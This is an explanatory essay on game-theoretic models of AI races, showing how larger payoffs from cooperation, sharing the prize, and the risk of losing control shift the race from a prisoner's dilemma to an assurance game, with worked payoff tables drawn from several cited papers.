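# How large cooperative payoffs change AI race games from prisoner's dilemmas to assurance games

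## The race as a game with four payoffs

An AI race is a contest between states or companies to build a very capable AI system before anyone else does. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, or superintelligence, which would greatly outperform people at nearly all of them. Many participants also think the race is dangerous. Their usual reason for continuing is that if they stopped, a rival would build the system instead. This reason rests on claims about incentives that can be written down and checked using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

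In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, called the hope of an international AI safety treaty "fanciful". He expected a lead of a year or more in superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage as lopsided as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991, and he thought a lead of mere months might be enough. He argued that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what it could gain by being first, so every signatory would be tempted to start a secret crash programme. If a few months of cheating could win everything, no agreement would hold. By contrast, the arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could overmatch the other by secretly building some more. He proposed that an alliance of democracies build a lead of perhaps two years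 and then offer its rivals a deal.

Part of this is a disputed factual claim about the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Opponents of a halt point to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a road map to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

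The argument for racing holds whatever the rival does, because a government that holds back loses if its rival races, and one that races wins if its rival holds back. So even a government that would happily see everyone stop has reason to race, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

### Two choices, four outcomes

The simplest model has two players, who each choose once without seeing the other's choice. Each can restrain, by holding back or slowing risky AI development under an agreed limit, or race, by developing at full speed. A player's payoff is R (reward) when both restrain, T (temptation) when it races alone, P (punishment) when both race, and S (sucker) when it restrains alone. Each payoff measures how good the outcome is in the player's own judgment, with its view of the dangers and its attitude to risk already included.

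Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to restrain, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing, so A races. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing, so A still races. Racing is therefore better for A whatever A believes about B. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

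A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Under mutual restraint, either player gains 2 by switching to racing. If only one player races, the other gains 1 by joining in. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium. Both players would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can restore it alone, and if a treaty established it, each would still have an incentive to race.

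Any game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The mathematician Albert Tucker named it. In the accompanying story, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray.

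An arms race is the textbook application. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a simple version. Building nuclear weapons costs a country 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. Building alone therefore yields 1, neither building yields 0, both building yields −1, and being the only one without weapons yields −2. These payoffs have the same order as in the running example, so two sensible countries both build and end up with −1 each instead of 0.

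### Greed, fear and the other games

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if its four payoffs fall in a particular order, but they don't have to. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses a distinction from the social sciences between two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the amount a player gains by racing when its rival restrains. Fear is P − S, the loss it avoids by racing when its rival also races. In the running example, greed is 2 and fear is 1. Aschenbrenner wrote of both motives, the incentive to race ahead and "the fear that others will act on this incentive".

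Either motive can exist without the other. The table below arranges the same four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, in different orders. Chicken and the assurance game also have equilibria in which the players choose at random, which the table omits.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example: T, R, P, S | Greed | Fear | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | Both race |
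| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | 3, 5, 1, 0 | −2 | 1 | Both restrain; both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | 2 | −1 | One races while the other restrains (two such equilibria) |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | 4 | 3 | Both race |
| Harmony game | R > T and S > P | 3, 5, 0, 1 | −2 | −1 | Both restrain |

In an assurance game, each player wants to restrain if the other restrains and to race if the other races. Many writers call it the stag hunt, after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A party of hunters can catch a deer only if every man keeps his post, but when a hare runs past one of them, he leaves to chase it because he can catch it alone. Rousseau attributed this to lack of foresight. Game theorists usually say that the hunter would rather have his share of the deer but doubts that the others will stay.

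The term "assurance" comes from the economist Amartya Sen's work on whether people save too little for later generations. His *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) distinguishes two cases. In the first, each person prefers not to contribute whatever the others do, so someone has to compel them all. In the second, each would contribute if sure that the others would, so a promise they can believe is enough. Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about which case the rivals are in.

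Building nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma, while firing them is an assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives two nuclear powers 0 each if both hold their fire and −4 each if both strike. If only one strikes, it suffers retaliation and gets −2, while the other gets −5 because the attack has destroyed some of what it would have fired back. (If retaliation were perfectly certain, so that striking first destroyed none of it, firing the weapons would be a harmony game.) The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that the nuclear comparison fails because making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. In the terms above, Ash's point is that S is very low. That makes fear large, but fear is present in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. The two games differ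 in whether T exceeds R, which doesn't depend on S.

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) uses games of this sort to explain why states that want only safety still arm against each other. As Abraham and colleagues summarise him, a country that arms for its own protection alarms its neighbours, especially when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and uncertainty about capabilities and intentions then pushes every side to escalate. A player motivated only by fear is in an assurance game.

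In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The worst outcome is for both to drive on, so a player who is certain that the rival will race does better to hold back. An AI race would be a game of Chicken if two hurried projects meant near-certain ruin and one alone did not. Trust would then encourage racing, because the surer A is that B will hold back, the more A expects to gain by racing. Clifton adds that each side has reason to commit itself early and publicly, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

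In deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither would gain from a treaty. In the harmony game, both sides hold back without one. The two sides may also have different kinds of payoffs. A country that is far ahead and thinks the technology fairly safe may prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, while its rival has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

### Who plays, and what restraint means

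These orderings depend on whose payoffs one models and on what a player gives up by holding back, and the literature varies on both.

Abraham and colleagues model two countries and assume that governments steer their companies, although they note that states, firms and researchers run overlapping races with different incentives. Roussel and colleagues also model two states, because so few places have the computing infrastructure and talent, and assume that states care mainly about survival, prosperity and position. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, treats companies as the players. A company weighs revenue, reputation and the risk of lawsuits, and its staff often care about the effects of their work. Its government can also lower T by fining firms that skimp on safety, or forbid the skimping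 outright, but no authority has that power over the United States and China.

The player might even be a single person. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that, for an ageing decision-maker, fast superintelligence could mean living more or less indefinitely instead of dying. Such a person may prefer T to R when the country as a whole would not.

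The strictest form of restraint is a moratorium, which Roussel and colleagues define as a complete temporary halt to the development of superintelligence. This follows the spirit of the October 2025 statement, which asked for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the public strongly supports it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, and restraint means keeping to a baseline pace instead of taking resources away from safety to go faster. If both keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of coming first, so R is ½A + ½B, where A is the value of being first and B the value of being second. If both accelerate, the chances are still even, but each country also loses c because the system is riskier, so P is ½A + ½B − c.

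Askell and colleagues define restraint even less strictly. A company cooperates if it keeps its spending on responsible development at an acceptable level, and it may otherwise compete as hard as it likes. The definition of restraint greatly affects R. A moratorium removes more of the danger than a safety standard does, but it also delays the medicines and economic growth people hope to get from AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, where restraint means that nobody builds, sets R at zero. An agreement that let both sides enjoy the benefits of AI would have a larger R, and if R is large enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

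### Which game people take it to be

Aschenbrenner is the writer critics most readily quote for the prisoner's dilemma. He never uses the term in the essay, but the reading is fair. He thinks the temptation to break out of an agreement would be overwhelming and the side left behind would have no hope. He also expects a neck-and-neck race to leave even the winner with a Pyrrhic victory.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) do use the term in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, with a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (psi) is a positive "rivalry coefficient". Alignment work, which keeps an AI system acting as its makers intend, slows capability growth, so a country that pauses to do more of it loses security if its rival carries on. Both countries therefore cut alignment work to the lowest level they can tolerate. The paper applies the same logic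 to competing AI laboratories.

Suppose a country reaches capability *a* if it races and a smaller capability *b* if it restrains. Under the formula, switching from restraint to racing adds *a* − *b* to its score whatever the rival does, so greed and fear both equal *a* − *b* and are positive. An assurance game requires negative greed, so it cannot arise. This holds however terrible the results of a race, because the formula has no term for them. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by saying that strategic defeat is an immediate threat and misaligned AI a prospective one. That may well describe how governments think, but it is an assumption, and the prisoner's dilemma rests on it. Even with that assumption, two racing countries are worse off by this measure than two restrained ones only if ψ is greater than 1. Below 1 the game is deadlock unless the cost of misalignment is added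 back.

Askell and colleagues lean the other way, though they never call the race an assurance game. They treat it as a possible collective action problem, a term that usually means each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. They require only that each does better by defecting given what it expects the others to do, which includes an assurance game in which everybody expects the others to defect. They list five things that make cooperation more likely. Four are changes to the payoffs already described: a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P. The fifth is trust, meaning confidence that the other side will cooperate.

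Trust makes no difference in the running example, because a player who is certain its rival will hold back still prefers 5 to 3. It begins to matter once R is above T. Askell and colleagues say in a note that the stag hunt is the easier problem, partly because any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, while some changes that solve a stag hunt would not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

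*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race is a stag hunt when the chance of an AI catastrophe is high enough, but a prisoner's dilemma when that chance is low. Roussel and colleagues credit Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with the view that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating against a rival who keeps to the baseline exceeds the shared cost c. When c is larger, they face an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

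## When cooperation pays more than winning

The running example is a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone yields 5 and mutual restraint only 3. Suppose an agreement becomes more valuable to both sides, so that R rises from 3 to 6 and then to 10, while T, P and S stay at 5, 1 and 0.

| R | Rival restrains: restrain or race | Rival races: restrain or race | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Nash equilibria |
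|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 | Both race |
| 6 | 6 or 5 | 0 or 1 | −1 | 1 | Both restrain; both race |
| 10 | 10 or 5 | 0 or 1 | −5 | 1 | Both restrain; both race |

With R at 6, a player who expects its rival to restrain gets 6 by restraining and 5 by racing. Neither side gains by racing alone, so mutual restraint is now an equilibrium. Raising R above T is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

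Raising R does not change the comparison in the third column. A player who expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining, because neither player can collect the reward for mutual restraint while the other is racing. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large R is, unless S exceeds P. A larger R does lower the critical belief, which is how confident a player must be that its rival will restrain before restraint is the better choice.

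Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that R > T mainly because T is low. In their view, a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that even a lone racer would do worse than it would under an agreement. R > T could also hold because R is high, if AI made mutual restraint so rewarding that winning the race would add little.

### Drexler's argument from abundance

The engineer Eric Drexler's 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* and his 2024 essay with the same title make the fullest case that cooperation can pay more than winning. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

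Drexler starts from the premise that AI will quickly multiply the resources people have to divide. AI systems can take over the tasks of research, including AI research, and then those of production. World output has grown by around 3.5% a year. At that rate, a 50% increase takes about 12 years and a thousandfold increase about 200, so no government has ever had to plan for a thousandfold increase. Drexler thinks a government might soon have to plan for one within a single planning horizon.

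He also assumes that extra resources matter less the more one has. Economists often express this with logarithmic utility, in which equal percentage gains have equal value, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth the same as going from $100 million to $200 million. Quiggin (2023), in *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism*, traces logarithmic utility to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli and reports that most recent estimates are close to it.

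Drexler concludes from these two premises that a fair share of a vastly larger total is worth nearly as much as a lopsided share. Suppose two sides each start with half of the total. If the total grows by 50% and one side takes 90% of it, the other ends up with 30% of what it had, which is worth fighting over. If the total grows a thousandfold and one side takes 90%, the other still has 200 times what it started with.

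The last premise is that trying to take nearly everything is risky, because it provokes resistance and could lead to a war that destroys more than the attempt would gain. Drexler argues that these risks make the expected gain negative, so each side does best to aim for a division the others consider reasonably fair. An essay in TIME compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, which everyone can reach if nobody sprints.

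### Testing the argument with logarithms

To check the claim that a fair share is "nearly as good", let the total grow M-fold, and measure each side's payoff as the natural logarithm (ln) of its final resources divided by its starting resources, so that ending where it began scores zero. A side that keeps its 50% share ends with M times its starting resources, worth ln(M). A side that goes from 50% to 90% ends with 1.8M times its starting resources, worth ln(1.8M).

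The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ln 1.8M = ln M + ln 1.8. The winner's edge, T − R, is therefore ln 1.8, or 0.59, whether resources grow by half or a thousandfold. Abundance alone never turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A larger M makes the edge a smaller share of the winner's payoff (8% when M is 1,000), but a player would still choose 7.50 over 6.91.

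Abundance affects the choice once the grab can fail. Suppose the grabber ends up back where it started with probability f, and otherwise takes its 90%. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth (1 − f) × ln(1.8M). Restraint is worth ln(M), so it is better when f is greater than ln(1.8) ÷ ln(1.8M).

| Growth in the total (M) | Half share (ln M) | 90% share (ln 1.8M) | Restraint is better if the chance of failure exceeds |
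|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

With modest growth, a side would hold back only if it expected its grab to fail more often than not. With thousandfold growth, a one-in-twelve chance of failure is enough to deter it, because it would be risking an enormous safe gain for a slightly bigger one. The threshold falls slowly as M rises, reaching 4% with millionfold growth.

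The table assumes that a failed grab destroys the abundance, through war or some disaster. If the rival wins instead and the failed grabber is left with 10% of the same enlarged total, restraint is better only when the chance of failure exceeds ln 1.8 ÷ ln 9, or about 27%. This threshold is the same for every M, so abundance gives a government no additional reason to hold back if the worst it fears from racing is coming second.

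In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that anyone bidding for dominance must take the risk of destructive failure into account, because even experts disagree about what present AI systems can do, and some research is secret. That makes 8% seem like a low threshold. But this uncertainty also makes it hard for either side to know the odds of such a failure, and a confident government may put them lower, like the member of the crowd in the ice story who bets he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

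### Where the curve flattens faster

Logarithmic utility does not fully support Drexler's conclusion, as he recognizes in a footnote to his 2024 essay. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year choosing first between staying at $100,000 and rising to $200,000, and then between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility treats the two differences as equal, but Drexler says most people would care far more about the first, because either fortune would transform their lives and the difference between them would matter little. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on the person's current position.

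A curve that flattens faster than the logarithm would capture this, such as a payoff of 1 − 1/x, where x is the final amount as a multiple of the starting amount. The winner's edge is then 0.44 divided by M, so it shrinks from 0.30 when M is 1.5 to 0.0004 when M is 1,000. Over the same range, the chance of failure above which restraint is better falls from 47% to 0.04%. But T stays above R when the grab is free of risk, as it would under any curve on which more is always better. Abundance can bring R arbitrarily close to T, but R exceeds T only if racing has some drawback, such as a risk of failure.

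Quiggin's remark about recent estimates favours plain logarithmic utility, but those estimates concern people's incomes, and nobody has measured how a state values additional wealth on the scale of trillions.

Drexler's footnotes also state the assumption that decision-makers face, in effect, a single choice about the whole expansion. A series of smaller choices creates different incentives. Seventeen successive expansions of 50% multiply resources almost a thousandfold, but a government that looks only one expansion ahead, and starts each one level with its rival, faces the 59% threshold every time. If an AI boom arrived as a series of good years, governments might never face the single large choice that the argument assumes.

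In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler assigns payoffs to the game between great powers. Mutual cooperation gives each side +95, a lone winner gets +100, the loser gets −100, and mutual pursuit of domination gives both "±100?", a gamble on survival. He says that with mutual confidence and informed, rational choice, states would cooperate. Taken literally, his payoffs imply otherwise, since 100 is more than 95, and if the gamble averages out at zero the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if a lone bid for domination has more than a 2.5% chance of ending in the loser's −100, each side does better to cooperate when the other does.

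The payoffs of 95 and 100 are close because Drexler counts material welfare. He concedes that this may leave out "the joys of crushing an adversary" and the recovery of "sacred national soil". If those raised T to 150, the chance of failure needed to favor cooperation would be 22%.

This is the most serious gap in the argument, because states and people partly want rank. A 90–10 split leaves the winner with nine times its rival's resources, however much there is to divide. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) goes further, arguing that zero-sum contests over position become more prominent as societies grow richer and satisfy their basic needs. If so, abundance would shift rivalry towards goods it cannot make more plentiful. Drexler replies that some desires have a limit and that more of the goods people value will be information, which one person can use without depriving another. He adds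 that everyone could get richer while relative wealth stays the same. In the 2018 talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor have orbital spacecraft. He admits that the wish for power over others "remains problematic".

### A model of an agreement that one side might break

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two powers would keep an AI agreement they had already signed. They study a proposed kind of AI chip with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders how its owner had used it, or block uses the agreement forbade. An appendix models the choice between keeping the rules and secretly breaking them. In the model, once one side discovers the other's cheating, it abandons the rules too, and an unrestricted race follows.

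The model has four quantities. (The P in two of them stands for probability, and has nothing to do with the payoff P.)

- U(C) is the value of the agreement to each side, which they fix at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both, worth 0.
- P(W | D) is the probability that a side wins the race, given that it was the first to defect.

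Losing the race is also worth 0. Cheating therefore pays U(W) with the probability that there is no catastrophe and the cheat wins, and the agreement is stable when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

The left side is the temptation payoff T, which accounts for the odds of success, and the right side is R, so the condition is R > T.

Aarne and Petrie give an example in which U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) is at least 0.1. Cheating is then irrational unless the cheat's chance of winning is above 0.74, or odds of about three to one. They think it plausible that inspection through the chips would catch violations before anyone could build such a lead. If P(doom) is 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.70. The threshold is much more sensitive to U(W), and they call defection "extremely tempting" when U(W) is 2 or above. At U(W) = 2, the threshold is 0.56 if P(doom) is 0.1, and P(doom) would have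 to be about one third to bring it back to roughly 0.75.

If the danger is great enough, the agreement holds even against a side that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this level at 1 ÷ U(W), but setting P(W | D) to 1 in their own condition gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). The two expressions agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct level is 33% and theirs is 67%, which errs on the side of caution. Above 2, their level is dangerously low. With U(W) at 3 and P(doom) at 40%, the agreement holds by their formula, although a side sure of winning would get 1.8 by breaking it and only 1 by keeping it.

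Their choice of 1.5 is a compromise on the question Drexler raises. They think U(W) lies between 2 and 10 if states value resources in proportion to the amount, depending on how much each would have under the agreement, and is near 1 if states care little for anything beyond keeping what they have. In the logarithmic example, where returning to the starting point has zero utility, U(W) is the ratio of ln(1.8M) to ln(M), which is 2.45 when M is 1.5, 1.26 when M is 10 and 1.09 when M is 1,000. Putting 1.09 into the corrected formula gives a threshold of 8%, the same as before.

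In the appendix, the payoff to the side that did not cheat, S, is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × (1 − P(W | D)). Suppose the first defector has a 70% chance of winning. With the illustrative numbers, the defector's payoff, T, is 0.95 and S is 0.41. If both sides start racing together with even chances, each gets P, which is 0.68. Mutual cooperation pays R, which is 1. Because R is higher than T, this is an assurance game. Faster detection lowers T and raises S. If detection were so fast that cheating first gave no advantage, P(W | D) would be one half and T, P and S would all be 0.68, so neither side would be tempted to cheat first or fear being left behind.

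Chips that physically block forbidden work can also enforce an agreement. They seem stronger than inspection, but if one side got around the block, its rival would still be bound, so P(W | D) could be higher than under inspection alone. The weakness of inspection is that both sides keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, which they could turn to dangerous work at once if the agreement collapsed.

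Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that assuming losing is as bad as catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is, because a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If losing were worth 0.5, the highest tolerable chance of winning in their illustration would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. They also note that a cheat with a huge lead could use some of it to work on safety, so any P(doom), however high, might fail to deter it.

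Getting a leader to sign a treaty is harder than keeping it in. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (U(W) = 1.5), a side with an 80% chance of winning outside the treaty would join only if it put P(doom) above 17%. The trailing side could make concessions to raise the agreement's value to the leader above 1.

### What abundance does for the loser

Abundance changes every payoff, including the loser's. In the logarithmic example, the loser's 10% share is 0.2M times what it started with, so S is ln(0.2M). If two racers each have an even chance of taking the 90% share, P is the average of ln(1.8M) and ln(0.2M).

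| M | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.41 | −0.11 | −1.20 |
| 10 | 2.89 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 7.50 | 6.91 | 6.40 | 5.30 |

All four payoffs rise by the same amount as M grows, so greed stays at 0.59 and fear at 1.10. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in every row.

Danger changes this, especially when resources are plentiful. Suppose a lone race has a 10% chance of failing and a mutual race a 30% chance, and any failure puts both sides back where they started. With M at 10, T is 2.60, R 2.30, P 1.25 and S 0.62, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. With M at 1,000 and the same dangers, T is 6.75, R 6.91, P 4.48 and S 4.77, which is a harmony game. Even if the other side races, a poor share of a thousandfold gain is worth too much to triple the risk of losing it by joining the race.

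The result holds only if the winner leaves the loser its 10%. If the winner left it a ten-thousandth of the enlarged total, the loser's resources would fall by 80%, even after thousandfold growth. Aschenbrenner's fear of a rival with an overwhelming military lead concerns S, and the promise of abundance doesn't address it. Drexler responds that advanced AI could design and build defences good enough to protect a weaker state, so one side's wealth need not threaten the other's security. He says in the essay that this claim needs further investigation, and the argument depends heavily on it.

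### Enmity and safety in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

The loser's expected payoff is also central to the model that most later work on AI races builds on. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

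A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth e times the safety level, which is the difference in expected payoff between winning and a rival winning. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals μ ÷ (e × *n*). If μ is at least e × *n*, every team chooses full safety.

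With μ at 0.5 (so that cutting corners can easily outweigh skill), the formulas for their three cases give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

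Lower enmity makes every case safer, and the race is safer when teams don't know where they stand. When they do know, the leader can take precautions only until they slow it down so much that the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. If the two are close, the leader can take very few. With two teams and no information, cutting enmity to 0.25 would remove the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

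*Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later extension of the model, finds that public knowledge of capabilities makes the participants better off when winning is less decisive. It also finds that the more the losing side's conduct affects safety, the more dangerous the race becomes.

Armstrong and colleagues derive a single equilibrium for each of their three cases, so their results don't include the two equilibria of an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues get both by replacing the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing, and by letting a disaster be worse than losing to the rival. In their model, the winner's advantage, W, corresponds to enmity, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W.

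Their appendix calculates how much harm a disaster must cause before pausing becomes the better choice, in multiples of the value of a safe win. The figures here are for two evenly matched states, with their assumed 15% risk of disaster from racing and fairly little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1). If the winner takes everything, a state that expects its rival to pause will also pause once the harm exceeds 1.6 safe wins, while a state that expects its rival to race will pause only above 8.9. If the loser gets 30% of the prize (W = 0.7), these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the prize therefore makes both R > T and S > P easier to meet, but S > P still requires a much worse disaster.

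### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a pledge by AI companies to give away a large share of any extremely high profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly for fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model to study its effect on safety.

The winner gives a fraction τ (tau) of the prize to good causes. Companies value those causes somewhat less than their own profits, and the shortfall is called "donation enmity", measured on the same scale as enmity towards a rival. Suppose enmity is 0.5, donation enmity is 0.3 and the winner pledges 80% of the prize. Without the pledge, a company values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 0.5. With the pledge, the winner gets 0.76, because most of the money goes to causes it values at 0.7 of its own profits. The loser gets 0.66,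 because it values those causes more than its rival's profits. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, which weakens the incentive to cut corners on safety.

Bova and colleagues find that a company often gains by pledging away money it might win, because the extra safety is worth more to it than the lost profit. With two companies, a μ of 2 and enmity of 0.5, each does better by pledging the entire windfall than by pledging nothing, provided donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. Companies are more willing to sign when the competition is more dangerous. With enough competitors, they will sign even if they would rather see a rival win than see the money go to the chosen causes.

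Teams still have an incentive to pledge when they know who is ahead. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and donation enmity is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% is the smallest that brings it to full safety. The leader then gets 0.75 for certain instead of a 50% chance of 1. Losers gain whenever the leader does. The leader would like to weaken a stronger pledge made earlier, but still prefers keeping it to having no pledge.

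*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of when rivals deploy AGI. When the second to deploy gets almost nothing, fear of being second pushes both to deploy early. If they split the gains equally, neither deploys too soon under any conditions in the model, and each waits until deployment is worthwhile apart from any advantage of going first.

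Sharing the prize changes the payoffs in a way that abundance alone could not. In the running example, with R at its original 3, if a player who races alone gives part of its prize to the one that held back, T falls and S rises by the amount transferred. When both race, each is equally likely to give and to receive, so P stays at 1.

| Payment to the player who held back | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
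| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Chicken |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | Harmony game |

If the payment for restraint is above 1, restraining while the rival races (S) is better than racing too (P), so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. The payment must exceed 2 before mutual restraint (R) is also better than racing while the rival restrains (T). Between 1 and 2, the game is Chicken. If mutual restraint were already worth 6, any payment above 1 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

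In this scheme, the winner of the race makes the payment. Bova and colleagues let the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, so no company gives up anything alone, but they recognise that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Between states, there is no court to enforce the payment. The side holding back must therefore believe it will be paid. If it doesn't, S stays at 0 in its own calculation, and it will race if its rival does.

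## How the risk of losing control changes the payoffs

The risk of losing control of AI changes the payoffs even if neither side promises to share the prize. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer, so each has to count that risk against racing even when it expects to win.

The chance of losing control depends mainly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will estimate that racing alone (T) pays off nearly the full value of the prize. Someone who thinks it is hard will multiply that value by the chance of keeping control, then subtract the expected loss from disaster. They will also lower their estimate of the payoff when both race (P), but not the payoff for mutual restraint (R), at least if restraint means that nobody builds the system. Two advisers can therefore agree about the rival's intentions and the value of winning but disagree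 about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

### The threshold

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces this to a short calculation. Let a safe win be worth W, a safe loss −W and a disaster −D. (This W is the whole value of winning, unlike the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model.) Let q be the loss-of-control probability, the chance that the winner's AI escapes its makers' control. If neither side builds, nothing changes, so R is 0. The other payoffs are:

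- T = (1 − q)W − qD, for racing alone.
- P = −qD, when both race with even chances, because the possible win and the possible loss cancel out.
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD, for restraining alone.

Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when qD > (1 − q)W, or equivalently when q > W ÷ (W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and an assurance game above it. The table uses W = 10 and D = 90, so a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the threshold is 10%.

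| q | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 0 | −0.9 | −10.8 | 9 | 9.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | 5 | 9.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | 0 | 9 | Borderline |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | −10 | 8 | Assurance game |
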